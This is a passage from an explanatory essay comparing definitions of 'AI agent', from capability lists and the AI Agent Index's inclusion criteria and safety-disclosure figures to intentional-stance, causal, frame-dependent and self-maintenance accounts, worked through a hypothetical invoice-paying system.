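"Yes" in this column means only that someone could describe the system as an agent. Russell and Norvig describe a pocket calculator as an agent that "chooses" to display 4 when given 2 + 2, but add that this hardly helps anyone understand calculators.

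Russell and Norvig themselves count two of these systems as agents. Their standard example is a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares, which cleans its square if it is dirty and otherwise moves to the other one. They also imagine a software agent, effectively a recommender system, that scans internet news, shows its users the interesting items and sells advertising.

### Bent's verdicts

Bent rated four kinds of system that she considers agents. She describes the ratings as qualitative and illustrative, and the research system is hypothetical.

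| Dimension | Smallville character | Personal assistant | Robot vacuum cleaner | Research system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental interaction | Intermediate to advanced | Intermediate | Threshold | Advanced |
| Goal-directed behaviour | Intermediate | Intermediate | Threshold | Advanced |
| Temporal coherence | Intermediate to advanced | Intermediate | Intermediate | Advanced |
| Learning and adaptation | Intermediate | Threshold | Weakest; cannot improve | Advanced |
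| Autonomy | Intermediate to advanced | Intermediate | Intermediate | Advanced |

The Smallville characters live in a simulated town. They use a language model to plan their days, move around, handle objects and coordinate with one another, and they store and later retrieve records of their experiences. Bent counts them as agents even though their actions affect only the simulation. Such effects would not meet the Index's criteria, which require write access to a computer.

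Besides simple chatbots, which fail all three of her requirements, she excludes basic classifiers and static expert systems.

Her case against static expert systems is harder to accept. She faults them for being unable to learn, but she doesn't fault the vacuum cleaner for this, and learning isn't one of her minimum requirements. She also objects that they rely on predefined responses.

Bent could remove the inconsistency by making learning a requirement. The vacuum cleaner would then fail, and a coding agent with a frozen model might too, depending on whether saving notes counts as learning. The personal assistant would probably pass, since it updates its record of the user's preferences.

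Alternatively, she could exclude expert systems only for her other reason, that they don't act on an environment. This would exclude a program that answers a doctor's questions, as she wants, but not an expert system connected to a chemical plant that reads the pressure, records which valves are closed, and works through a prepared series of steps until the pressure falls. That system can't learn, but it acts, keeps state and pursues an objective over several steps, much as the vacuum cleaner does when it navigates a room and returns to its charger. It seems better to count both as agents, because a system can change its environment a great deal without getting any better at it.

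Russell and Norvig treat learning as something that improves an agent. Their two-square cleaner never learns, but they show that it can still be rational, meaning that no other agent could be expected to score higher. This holds if the cleaner earns a point for each clean square at each moment and loses none for moving, the layout is known in advance, and clean squares stay clean. If dirt can return, a cleaner that learns where and when dirt appears will do better.

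They would also disagree with Bent about how autonomous her vacuum cleaner is. They say an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's knowledge instead of its own observations. Bent uses the word to mean the ability to keep working without outside help, so she can give an intermediate rating to a machine that never improves.

The two definitions agree on vacuum cleaners partly because they concern different machines. The textbook's cleaner reacts only to the square it is on and has no map or memory of where it has been, so it would fail Bent's requirement for state.

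### The disputed cells

**Thermostat.** Bent's smart-home example suggests that a sophisticated thermostat might meet her state criterion. An ordinary thermostat fails because it does not plan. One that worked out when to start the heating so that the bedroom reached 20 degrees by seven would be harder to exclude.

Foster does not discuss thermostats, but the Kubernetes operator he excludes works like one.

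**Robot vacuum cleaner.** Foster excludes a robot that follows a predefined trajectory. A vacuum cleaner with a map is closer to a planner because it works out its own route, but its manufacturer has already specified its possible movements and what counts as a clean floor, so it doesn't generate behaviour in the open-ended way he requires. A household robot that could act on "get the flat ready for my mother's visit" would have a much stronger claim to being an agent.

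A **chatbot with memory** is the most difficult case for Foster's definition. Suppose it teaches someone French for three months. It has a goal, remembers the student's mistakes and devises lessons that nobody wrote in advance. Its actions are messages, and Foster includes people among the things an agent can interact with. On that reading, it has all four of his components.

But he also describes agentic systems as autonomous, meaning that they act on their own initiative as well as in response to requests. A tutor that waits for each message doesn't do this. This alone doesn't rule the tutor out, because initiative is not one of the four components, and the same objection would apply to a coding agent that waits for instructions.

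Under Bent's definition, memory removes only part of the objection to calling the chatbot an agent. She would still have to count a change in the student as an effect on the environment, as she does with a recommender's influence on its users. The Index is stricter, since conversation with users alone does not meet its criteria.

The Index lists ChatGPT and Claude even though ordinary chat falls below its minimum level of autonomy. Staufer and colleagues point out that modes of the same product can have very different levels of autonomy, and a "deep research" mode exceeds the minimum. A product can therefore qualify although many conversations with it would not.

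**Fixed workflow.** Scheduling a payment makes a lasting change, so the invoice program meets Bent's requirement for an effect. It probably fails her requirement for planning because a programmer has already set the order of the steps. But the difference from the vacuum cleaner is small. If the programmer added a branch for invoices with the wrong amount, the program would respond to a known problem much as the cleaner responds to a low battery.

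Foster would exclude the program because its course of action is set before any invoice arrives. It also fails the Index's criteria because, although it can make three tool calls without help, it does not choose which tools to use.

A platform may appear in the AI Agent Index even if a particular program running on it doesn't qualify as an agent. Thirteen of the 30 entries are enterprise platforms, including n8n and Zapier, according to the Index website. Companies typically use these platforms to build workflows in which a model handles some of the steps. Staufer and colleagues assessed the most capable agent that a customer could readily build on each platform, so a buyer can learn little from a listing about the program a particular company has built.

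**Recommender system.** Bent counts a recommender as an agent only if it has an effect through its users' behaviour, keeps lasting information about them and clearly pursues a goal. She thinks many recommenders fail because they only match statistical patterns. Foster would probably say a typical recommender executes a policy with adjustable settings, since it ranks the same catalogue differently for each user but uses a ranking method already in place. A typical recommender also fails the Index's criteria because nobody gives it a task and it has no tools to choose from.

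**Coding agent.** Bent treats a language model with tools as a borderline case. There is a strong case for counting a coding agent, since its edits last and it works through several steps to fix a fault, but it is unclear whether it keeps enough state between interactions.

Foster's examples include a software-engineering agent that edits and deploys code and a personal assistant that handles email, calendars and purchases. He doesn't check either against his four components. On a strict reading, his memory requirement would exclude a coding agent that started every session with no memory of earlier ones.

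A system without persistent state could still enter the Index, because Staufer and colleagues record what kind of memory each product has but do not require it to have any. Claude Code's entry describes a hierarchy of text files. Removing those files might change whether Claude Code qualifies under Foster's definition, but would not affect its place in the Index.

The continuously running personal assistant would probably meet the Index's criteria, since it uses tools, pursues broad goals and changes things outside itself. OpenClaw is missing from the list largely because the Index describes products as they stood on 31 December 2025. Staufer and colleagues mention OpenClaw only as having attracted attention in 2026.

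### How the 2025 Index chose its 30 systems

Staufer and colleagues did not set out to define "agent". They wanted to document important products, and needed to decide which ones to include. In the edition published in February 2026, a system has to meet four criteria for agency:

- Autonomy: it can do most tasks independently, though it may need a person for critical decisions. This corresponds to the second of five published levels of autonomy.
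- Goal complexity: it can pursue a high-level objective by breaking it into parts. In practice, it must be able to make at least three tool calls reliably by itself, without step-by-step instructions.
- Environmental interaction: it can make substantial changes directly. In practice, it needs write access to a computer and the ability to choose its tools.
- Generality: it can handle vague instructions and adapt to new tasks.

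These tests are much easier to apply than Bent's requirement for a "meaningful" change, but the number three is somewhat arbitrary. The flight-booking program described earlier finished its job with two calls, but it could still qualify because the criterion concerns what a system can do, not how many calls a particular task needs.

The researchers relied on public documents, websites and demonstrations, and tried the products' interfaces where possible, but they did not test whether the products could make three calls reliably. Their judgments about what the products can do therefore depend heavily on what developers chose to publish.

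A system that met the agency criteria also had to meet at least one of three conditions for impact. The first was that it had at least 10,000 searches or, if it was open source, 20,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub. The second was that its developer was worth at least $1 billion. The third was that its developer belonged to one of several groups of prominent AI companies, including those that had signed certain safety commitments.

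Finally, a system had to meet three practical conditions: the public could use it, it needed little setup and no programming expertise, and it could do general-purpose work. GitHub Copilot failed the last condition because it only helps with code. Anthropic advertises Claude Code for coding, but it passed because it can do many other jobs by writing and running code.

The search began with 95 candidates and ended with 30 systems. The Index grouped some companies' products into single entries, so a product missing from the list did not necessarily fail a criterion. An excluded product may also still be an agent. A legal program that worked independently for days might meet both Bent's and Foster's definitions, but the Index would exclude it because its purpose is narrow.

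The word "agent" also influenced which systems qualified before the researchers applied any criteria. To find candidates, they asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for significant AI agents, specifying in one prompt that these should be "actually agentic, not just AI chatbots". They then compared the answers with existing lists and consulted two experts on Chinese products. This search could easily have missed a product that had the right abilities but that nobody called an agent.

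### The first edition

Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Agent Index*, had documented 67 systems available by the end of 2024. They used four characteristics from the 2023 paper by Chan and colleagues:

- Underspecification: the system can reach a goal without precise instructions.
- Directness of impact: it can affect the world with little or no human involvement.
- Goal-directedness: it acts as if pursuing a particular objective.
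- Long-term planning: it can construct a plan and carry it out step by step.

The first edition required a system to show a combination of its criteria "to some significant degree". The second edition requires all four of its criteria, and its practical tests make disagreements easier to settle. It makes long-term planning part of goal complexity. Its environmental interaction criterion resembles the earlier directness of impact, and its generality criterion covers much of underspecification but adds the ability to adapt to new tasks. Neither list includes persistent state.

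Casper and colleagues judged candidates partly by comparison with ChatGPT-4o, which could hold an open-ended conversation and search the web, and excluded those that were not meaningfully more agentic, including IBM WatsonX. A year later, the Index included both ChatGPT and IBM's watsonx Orchestrate. The two decisions are consistent because companies had added new features and the IBM product listed was specifically for building agents. But a comparative threshold makes the meaning of "agent" depend on which chatbot is current, whereas a requirement for write access stays the same.

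The two editions also cover different kinds of system. Of the 67 systems in the first, 18 came from universities, and 50 specialised in software engineering or computer use. The second excludes coding-only tools. Casper and colleagues left general frameworks for building agents out of the first edition unless they had a qualifying flagship system, but enterprise platforms for building agents are the largest group in the second. The first edition also includes, at the researchers' discretion, a few systems that companies had announced but not released, such as OpenAI's o3, which the later rule on public availability would have excluded.

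### How the safety findings depend on who was counted

Staufer and colleagues looked for eight pieces of safety information about each of 30 systems and found no public information for 135 of the 240.

| Type of system | Number of systems | Safety fields without information | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 12 | 42 of 96 | 44% |
| Browser | 5 | 24 of 40 | 60% |
| Enterprise | 13 | 69 of 104 | 66% |
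| All | 30 | 135 of 240 | 56% |

If the researchers had left out the enterprise platforms, the total would have been 66 of 136, or 49%. The result would have changed from "more than half" to "just under half", even though each company's disclosures stayed the same.

The choice of fields also matters. *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, a University of Cambridge press release about the Index, lists the fields as guardrails, isolation of the system from other software, risk evaluation, safety evaluation, outside testing, benchmarks, rewards for reporting security flaws, and known incidents. Benchmarks often measure ability rather than safety, and an empty entry for known incidents may mean only that nothing has gone wrong.

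Browser agents had the worst record in the press release, at 64% against 63% for enterprise agents, but enterprise agents have the worst record in the revised paper. The order of the two groups is unreliable because browser agents have only 40 fields, so changing one entry moves their share by 2.5 percentage points. Both versions contain considerably more information about chat agents.

Staufer and colleagues also found that only four of the 30 systems (13%) had safety evaluations specific to the agent, as opposed to the model inside it: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. The AI Agent Index's *Further Details* compares the same four with the 13 agents that have "frontier levels of autonomy", which makes the share 31%. The second figure is more relevant to someone worried about the most autonomous products.

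The number four depends on what counts as an evaluation of an agent, and a stricter count would be nearer two. Elsewhere in the paper, Staufer and colleagues say that only ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use have a dedicated system card, a document in which a developer reports its safety tests. The entry for Claude Code refers to the system card for Opus 4.5, a model it can run, and that card includes a section on misuse of agents.

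Comparisons between the editions need similar care, because the share of systems with published results of internal safety evaluations more than doubled while the number stayed at five. Casper and colleagues found such results for five of 67 systems (7.5%). In the second edition, 25 of 30 systems had none, leaving five (17%).

The number of systems with a published safety policy rose from 13 to 15, but their share rose from 19% to 50%, mostly because the total fell from 67 to 30. The new impact conditions also favour large companies, and one of them favours companies that have signed safety commitments. Such companies are more likely to have a policy to publish. The share of systems with evidence of outside testing barely changed, from six of 67 to three of 30. Researchers would have to follow the same products from one year to the next to find out whether disclosure was improving.

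## How do definitions based on goals, causes or inner organisation differ?

Bent, Foster and the AI Agent Index all define an agent by what it can do. Other definitions depend on how well a goal explains the system's behaviour, how the system would respond if the world worked differently, or how it maintains its own organisation. A system can have every ability on the earlier lists and still not meet these definitions, or meet them with few of those abilities.

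Suppose, as a test case, that we take the version of the invoice system in which a language model chooses which of five tools to call, and that it also keeps notes about suppliers from one day to the next. This system stores state, selects its actions and moves money to carry out an instruction to pay genuine invoices. It therefore probably meets Bent's requirements and has Foster's four components. The rival definitions don't mention this system, so the judgements here about whether it meets them are inferences.

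### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that we treat something as an agent when doing so helps us understand and predict it. He set out the idea in a 1971 paper, "Intentional Systems", and *Agentic AI and Multiagentic* (2025) applies it to AI. Taking the intentional stance towards a system means assuming that it has beliefs and desires and will act rationally on them. Someone playing chess against a computer does this when she asks which move would be best for it.

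Dennett contrasts this with two other ways of making predictions. The physical stance uses the laws of physics and what a thing is made of, as when an astronomer predicts an orbit. The design stance uses knowledge of what a thing is for, as when someone expects an alarm clock to ring at seven.

The intentional stance works well for the invoice system. If an invoice arrives with an unfamiliar bank account, someone who assumes the system wants to pay only genuine invoices can predict that it will check with the supplier. Deriving the same prediction from the model's weights would take an enormous calculation.

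One objection is that anyone can take this stance towards anything, for example by saying that a falling stone "wants" to reach the ground. Dennett answers that the description has to be useful, but this leaves open how useful it has to be.

### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn usefulness into a probability. An observer has a record of a system's inputs and outputs and compares two kinds of explanation for it. A "device" explanation is a rule that links inputs directly to outputs. An "agent" explanation names a goal and assumes that the system pursues it fairly competently. If the observer starts with no preference between the two, Bayes' rule gives

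P(agent | behaviour) = *G* / (*G* + *D*).

*G* is the probability of the observed behaviour averaged over all the goals the observer considers, and *D* is its probability averaged over all the rules. The averages can give more weight to simpler explanations.

A thrown stone counts as a device, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why it follows a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if it's too cold, start heating" and "keep the room near 20 degrees" are about equally simple. The policy network in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, is easier to describe as an agent, because "it wants to win at Go" is much shorter than the list of its weights.

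Orseau and colleagues tested the method on a triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four balloons. The observer considers four goals, one for each balloon. A device's next move depends only on its last move and what is in the square ahead, which still allows about 280 trillion different rules. The probabilities they report imply the following odds:

| Path | Better explanation | Approximate odds |
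|---|---|---|
| 25 steps in circles | Device | More than 200 million to 1 |
| Straight to a balloon | Agent | 940 to 1 |
| To a balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | Agent | 98,000 to 1 |
| 100 random moves | Device | 12 to 1 |

Under this method, a goal is still the better explanation for the 66-step route, because the difficulty of reaching that balloon outweighs the wasted steps. A triangle that follows the walls is classed as a device, although an observer may be tempted to say that it wants to avoid them.

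Armstrong and Mindermann's proof that any reward fits any behaviour doesn't rule out this method, because the observer considers only a short list of goals and assumes some competence. But the result depends on those assumptions. On one path, for example, the triangle heads for one balloon and then turns towards another. An observer who allows for a change of goal concludes that the triangle is an agent, while one who doesn't would prefer the device explanation, because the path is a poor route to any single balloon.

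The method can give a different verdict from a test of what a system is able to do, in either direction. Suppose the invoice system's first thousand invoices are routine, and it reads, looks up and pays every time. Its record is identical to the fixed workflow's, and a three-step rule explains it at least as well as a goal does. The observer has no reason to call the system an agent, although it could have emailed a supplier at any point. AlphaGo's policy network, by contrast, reacts to each position without remembering how it played earlier ones. It fails Bent's requirement for state, but the agent explanation fits it very well.

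Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, object that this approach considers only what a system actually does. A rock that is the right size to block a pipe is perfectly suited to stopping the water, but only by accident. They also point out that if a system makes a single yes-or-no choice, a description of its behaviour is already so short that naming a goal can't shorten it.

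### Would it act differently if its actions had different effects?

Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A profit-maximising firm would change its price if it learned that customers had become more sensitive to cost. The rock would not change if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent under this definition.

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares, which can go left or right. The ground is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go with probability *p* = 0.75 and otherwise slides the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability *q* = 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The mouse scores 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't.

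A mouse that heads right can succeed in two ways. It may keep its footing and find the cheese on the right, or slip and find the cheese on the left. Its chance of success is

*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) = 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70.

If it heads left, its chance is 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30. It should therefore go right.

The researcher now changes the ice or the location of the cheese, and lets the mouse learn about the change over many trials.

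| *p*, chance of keeping its footing | *q*, chance that the cheese is on the right | Success if it heads right | Success if it heads left | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |

In the third row the ice is so slippery that the mouse does best by heading away from the cheese and sliding back towards it. In the first row, a clockwork toy that always goes right would do as well as the mouse and look no different. The two differ in the second and third rows, where the mouse heads left and the toy still goes right.

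Further experiments show what the mouse wants. Suppose the researcher hands out cheese at random, regardless of where the mouse ends up. The mouse then has no reason to adjust to the ice, so it cared about its position only as a way of getting cheese. If its choice of direction stops affecting its position, it also has no reason to respond to the cheese's location, so its earlier responses were aimed at the outcome.

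Kenton and colleagues turn these experiments into a procedure that labels each variable as a decision, a goal or neither. They prove that the labels are correct under assumptions including that agents always choose the best possible response and that researchers can change every part of the system as they like. These two assumptions rarely hold in real systems, although software simulations come closer to meeting them.

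The mouse must also have a chance to find out about a change. If the researcher moves the cheese on a single trial without warning, even a clever mouse will go the wrong way. In earlier theory, either all the agents in a system knew about a change or none did. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) extends the theory to agents that know about some changes and not others.

### A policy frozen after training

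An ordinary thermostat fails this test. If somebody rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will keep turning it on when the room is cold. But designers who knew about the rewiring would have built a different thermostat. Kenton and colleagues therefore say that the thermostat and the process that created it together form an agent, but that the thermostat alone is not one.

They treat reinforcement learning in the same way. Training in a different environment would produce a different policy, so the training process is an agent. The finished policy generally isn't one, because it is frozen and won't adapt when its actions start to have different effects. Being an agent therefore doesn't depend on skill, since the training process is an agent even while it plays badly and may produce a frozen program that beats every human at its game without being an agent.

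*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) uses a related definition but also requires that the system can represent how its actions relate to outcomes. The thermostat does not meet this requirement either, because the relevant physics is only implicit in its design.

Including the creation process can change a safety assessment. A recommender system may push people towards extreme views because the clicks of people with such views are easier to predict. One proposed remedy is to reward the system for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, instead of for actual clicks. An earlier analysis judged this safe. Kenton and colleagues reply that its safety depends on how the company built the model of the user. If the company used past clicks, a change in how people react to recommendations would change the model's predictions, and therefore what the recommender learns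 to show. The system would then be influencing opinions in a goal-directed way, even if it had no tools and failed the Index's criteria.

The language model in the invoice system also has frozen weights, but the system can still adapt. Suppose the payment tool starts taking amounts in pence instead of pounds. The fixed workflow still enters 118 for a £118 invoice, and the supplier receives £1.18. The model may respond to the tool's new description, or to the small sum in the confirmation, by entering 11,800 next time. If it saves a note about the change, it will also enter amounts in pence in later runs.

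Whether the invoice system's policy has changed depends on whether "policy" means the frozen model's response to a given prompt or how the whole system handles an invoice. The second reading seems better, because the mouse's brain may also follow a fixed rule for learning from experience, and nobody concludes that the mouse failed to adapt. On this reading, the invoice system is an agent to the extent that it adjusts to changes it can detect. A tester who checked only for memory, tools and planning could fail to distinguish a system that adjusts from one that keeps underpaying suppliers.

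The causal procedure can mistake two agents for one when they share a goal. Kenton and colleagues apply it to a person and a robot that want exactly the same outcome, and it wrongly assigns all their decisions to one agent. An accountant and an invoice system that both aim to pay genuine invoices could also be classed as one agent, and that result wouldn't help anyone work out which of them had made a mistake.

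### Agency relative to a frame

The results also depend on which variables the researcher includes. If she leaves out the cheese, the mouse's position will look like its goal. Some reinforcement-learning systems have an actor that picks actions and a critic that predicts their reward. A detailed model of such a system contains two agents with different goals, while a coarser model contains only one. Kenton and colleagues regard both models as accurate.

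Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that the whole concept of agency has this character. They start with four conditions and find that each depends on a choice by the observer:

- An agent has a boundary. For a person using a stick, the boundary could be at the hand or at the end of the stick.
- An agent is the source of its own actions. A bird flapping its wings seems to be, and a wall that falls when a wrecking ball hits it doesn't. But the answer can change with the choice of causal variables.
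- An agent has a goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could have the goal of setting it to 20 degrees, so the observer needs some principle for deciding which goals are meaningful.
- An agent adapts. A fixed policy gives different outputs for different inputs, which one observer may call adaptation. Another may say that it never adapts, because it always gives the same output for the same input.

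The four choices together make up a reference frame. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) separates the model from the harness, which manages its context and actions, and from the environment. The choice of boundary matters a great deal for the invoice system, because the model alone only produces text, while the model, harness and notes together remember suppliers and pay them. A verdict based on ability is therefore not overturned because it depends on the reference frame, but it is incomplete until the tester says where the system ends.

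Abel and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal proof and no established rule for choosing a frame. They also call the choices arbitrary, which seems too strong. A car's speed also depends on a frame of reference, but the police have a good reason to measure it relative to the road. An auditor has an equally good reason to include the payment tool and the notes, since both affect where the money goes. One principle that Abel and colleagues suggest investigating, from Dennett, is to choose the frame that best predicts or explains what happens.

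### Levels of abstraction

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, had already made agenthood depend on how an observer describes a system. A level of abstraction is the set of features that the observer takes into account. At a given level, they look for three properties:

- interactivity: the system responds to a stimulus by changing its state;
- autonomy: it can change its state without a stimulus;
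- adaptability: it can change the rules by which its state changes.

Suppose the invoice system starts work every morning and, after a dispute with a supplier, begins to check that supplier's invoices more carefully. The accountant and the engineer might disagree about whether it is an agent.

| | Accountant, who sees invoices, emails and payments | Engineer, who also sees the timer, notes and code |
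|---|---|---|
| Interactivity | Yes | Yes |
| Autonomy | Yes: it starts by itself | No: a timer starts it |
| Adaptability | Yes: it now follows a stricter rule | No: a note has changed, but the rules for using notes haven't |

The system is an agent at the accountant's level but not at the engineer's. Under Bent's and Foster's definitions, whether a system is an agent doesn't depend on the level, because a system keeps its abilities when somebody learns how it produces them.

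*Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) objects that the three properties leave out goals, although people typically build artificial systems for specific objectives. A screensaver that reacts to the mouse, moves by itself and occasionally rewrites its own drawing rules at random would have all three properties, but it would be odd to call it an agent.

The omission makes more sense given that Floridi and Sanders wanted to show that something can do good or evil without free will, mental states or responsibility. They model morality as a threshold on what the observer can measure. An agent is good if all its actions respect the threshold and evil if any action violates it. For the invoice system, the threshold might be that no money goes to an unverified account. One payment to such an account would make the system "evil" in this technical sense, regardless of its goal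 or who is responsible for the loss.

*Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008), a reply to their work, asks whether a program that changes its own programming could become so autonomous that its original designer is no longer responsible for it. The system looks adaptable at the accountant's level because the accountant can't see the code the designer wrote, so adaptability at that level is a poor reason to think the designer is no longer responsible.

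### Systems that maintain themselves

*Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) argues that a genuine agent draws its own boundary. If a system were an individual only because an observer treated it as one, the observer would already have to be an individual, which might require another observer, and so on without end. The paper argues that living things escape this regress because they produce and repair themselves, including the membrane or skin that separates them from everything else.

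They set three conditions. The system must define its own individuality, be an active source of its interaction with the environment, and regulate that interaction according to norms of its own. Their examples show why they want all three:

| Case | Individual? | Active source? | Own norm? | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell taking in substances by passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if the cell benefits | No |
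| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten whose mother warms it | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

For a system to be an active source, Barandiaran and colleagues require that it sometimes alter the conditions of its interaction with the environment, but not that it supply most of the energy. A person who dives off a cliff falls in much the same way as one who slips, but the diver brought the fall about. A gliding bird lets the wind carry it and steers with small movements.

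A norm is something the system can fail to meet, as a bacterium can fail to find food. The laws of physics aren't norms for planets, because planets can't fail to obey them. The bacterium's norms come from the conditions it needs to stay alive. In the full definition, an agent is a network of processes that depend on one another and would run down in isolation. It must also adjust its exchanges with the environment in ways that help to keep some of those processes going.

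The invoice system doesn't meet this definition. The people who built and use it define its identity, and "pay genuine invoices" is the company's norm. If it pays the wrong person, the company loses money, but the system's weights and software don't change. A program that had to earn the money for its own computing, and stopped running when it couldn't pay, would come closer to meeting the definition. Barandiaran and colleagues don't require an agent to be alive, and they suggest that networks of habits or patterns of brain activity might also sustain themselves.

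The causal and biological definitions can classify a bacterium differently. If a chemical that used to lead to food began to lead to poison, an individual bacterium might well keep swimming towards it. It would then fail Kenton and colleagues' test, unless the tester included the evolution that produced the bacterium.

Abel and colleagues take their four conditions largely from Barandiaran and colleagues, but conclude that even an agent's boundary depends on the observer. The bacterium is a difficult case for this view because its membrane exists regardless of the observer. Still, deciding which processes belong to a self-maintaining network takes some judgment. For example, a person and her gut bacteria help keep each other alive, yet most people count them separately.

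A more practical objection is that the definition counts a bacterium as an agent but not a program that can empty a bank account, so it is a poor guide to which systems need supervision. Bent avoids this problem by setting aside deeper questions of agency and describing the systems that people already call agents.

### Agentic and agentive systems

In *Critique of Agent Model*, Xing, Deng and Hou (2026) also look inside the system, but with an interest in building agents. They compare systems on five dimensions: goal, identity, decision-making, self-regulation and learning. They call a system "agentic" if its competence comes from workflows and other scaffolding that engineers put around a model, and "agentive" if its capabilities arise within the system itself. They regard only the latter as genuine agency.

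The invoice system is agentic. Its goal comes from an instruction, and its identity comes from the role described in its standing prompt. Its learning consists of notes in a file, and the software around the model determines when it runs. *Position* (2025) warns against treating language-model agents as normal agents because of an "identity crisis", which it calls on researchers to measure.

Xing and colleagues propose an alternative design, the Goal-Identity-Configurator. It would break large goals into smaller ones, revise its own identity over time, and simulate the results of possible actions before choosing one. A learned component, the configurator, would regulate how the system works, and the system would direct its own learning from real and simulated experience. They expect it to be more autonomous but still want humans to oversee it.

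It is hard to say what counts as "within" the system. The simulations in this design rely on a world model that engineers train separately, and if that model can belong to the system, it isn't obvious why a file of notes can't. Goals that training puts into a model's weights also come from outside, just earlier. The distinction is clearer as a question about who has to adapt the system to new kinds of task. The competence is mostly the engineers' if they must write a new workflow for each kind, whereas more of it is the system's own if it can reorganise itself for a task nobody prepared it for.

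This brings the distinction close to Foster's, since his policy generator must also handle tasks that nobody modelled in advance. But he would accept the invoice system as it stands, because it doesn't matter to him whether a person supplied the goal or the memory is a separate file.

### After a payment to a fraudster

Suppose the invoice system pays £9,000 to a fraudster who copied a supplier's letterhead and gave his own bank account. The accountant wants to predict what the system will do with the next suspicious invoice. She can take the intentional stance without knowing whether the system is really an agent. She supposes that it wants to clear invoices quickly and trusts a familiar letterhead, then checks whether this predicts its behaviour better than a simple rule such as "pay if the amounts match". The stance suits her purpose as long as she drops the supposed goal when it no longer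 helps her predict what the system will do.

The engineer who has to redesign the system needs to know why it paid the invoice. If she suspects that it was trying to keep the number of unpaid invoices low, she can run a copy in which paying an invoice no longer reduces that number, and make sure the copy can learn this. If the copy becomes more careful, the number was probably one of the system's aims. If it pays just as quickly, she should look for another cause, perhaps in how it reads letterheads. She can use the result to decide what to change about the system's incentives, while a list of its abilities would help her decide what to restrict, starting with the payment tool.

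Calling the system an agent doesn't tell the manager who is responsible. Floridi and Sanders would let him say the system did something wrong without holding it responsible for the loss. The biological definition matters more if someone proposes to punish the system, because a fine would cost the company money but wouldn't threaten anything the system maintains for itself.

To assign responsibility among people, the manager needs to know who had control. In *(No) Separation of Concerns*, Cheong, Gao and colleagues (2026) reviewed 33 philosophy papers on the ethics of AI agents. They recommend that teams using coding agents decide which choices an agent must refer to a person and record who approved what. Such a record would show the manager whether the accountant approved the new bank account or the system accepted it without asking.

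## How do companies, regulators and courts use the term?

Companies that sell AI agents define them differently. Anthropic's definition requires the language model to direct its own process and tool use, which excludes workflows. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* (2025) defines agents as systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", and excludes applications whose model doesn't control the workflow, such as simple chatbots. Harrison Chase of LangChain defined an agent more loosely in 2024 as a system that uses a language model to decide an application's control flow, meaning which part of the program runs next.

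According to *Validity Is What You Need* (Benthall and Clark, 2025), the chipmaker Nvidia lists four abilities of an agentic system. The system perceives by gathering data from several inputs, reasons by drawing inferences, acts through connections to other software, and learns by refining itself with feedback.

The table applies these definitions to the two versions of the invoice program and to a router, in which a model reads a customer's message and picks one of three prepared procedures. Anthropic classes the router and the fixed workflow as workflows. The other classifications in the table are inferences.

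| Company | Main requirement | Router | Fixed invoice workflow | Invoice system that chooses its tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The model directs the process | No | No | Yes |
| OpenAI | The system completes a task for a user, and the model controls the workflow | Probably no | No | Yes |
| LangChain | A model decides the control flow | Yes | No | Yes |
| Nvidia | The system perceives, reasons, acts and learns | Only if it learns | Only if it learns | Only if it learns |

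LangChain's definition is the easiest to meet, because a single decision is enough. Nvidia's doesn't depend on who set the order of the steps, so the fixed workflow could qualify if the company retrained its model on the accountant's corrections. Of the four, only OpenAI's mentions acting on someone's behalf, the second everyday meaning of "agent".

### Agent washing

"Agent washing" means selling an existing product, such as a chatbot, as an AI agent without giving it much more ability to act. Gartner, a technology advisory firm, estimated in June 2025 that only about 130 of the thousands of "agentic AI" vendors were selling real agents. Its press release didn't name the 130, and the number depends on the definition used. For example, a company that sells routers would count under LangChain's definition but not Anthropic's. The estimate suggests that relabelling is common but doesn't reliably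 show how common.

In October 2025, for example, the Bank of Singapore announced a tool that drafts reports on where clients' wealth came from. The bank said agentic systems have "intelligent initiative" and can start tasks independently. Osmond and Jego point out that the tool does nothing until a member of staff uploads documents. This contradicts the claim about initiative, but the tool could still be an agent, since many coding agents also wait for a person.

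A company can also increase the number of agents it counts by reorganising its code. Benthall and Clark note that developers often split a task among several calls to a language model and label the result a "multi-agent system". They compare this to dividing a program into subroutines. Splitting the task may improve performance, but it doesn't by itself give the parts their own goals or change who is responsible for them.

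Besides helping sales, the label may help a company shift blame to its product. If the company says "the agent" made a decision, people may pay less attention to the developer who gave it access to a database. Osmond and Jego similarly think that official documents describing an AI system as having "full control" draw regulators' attention away from the permissions that developers set.

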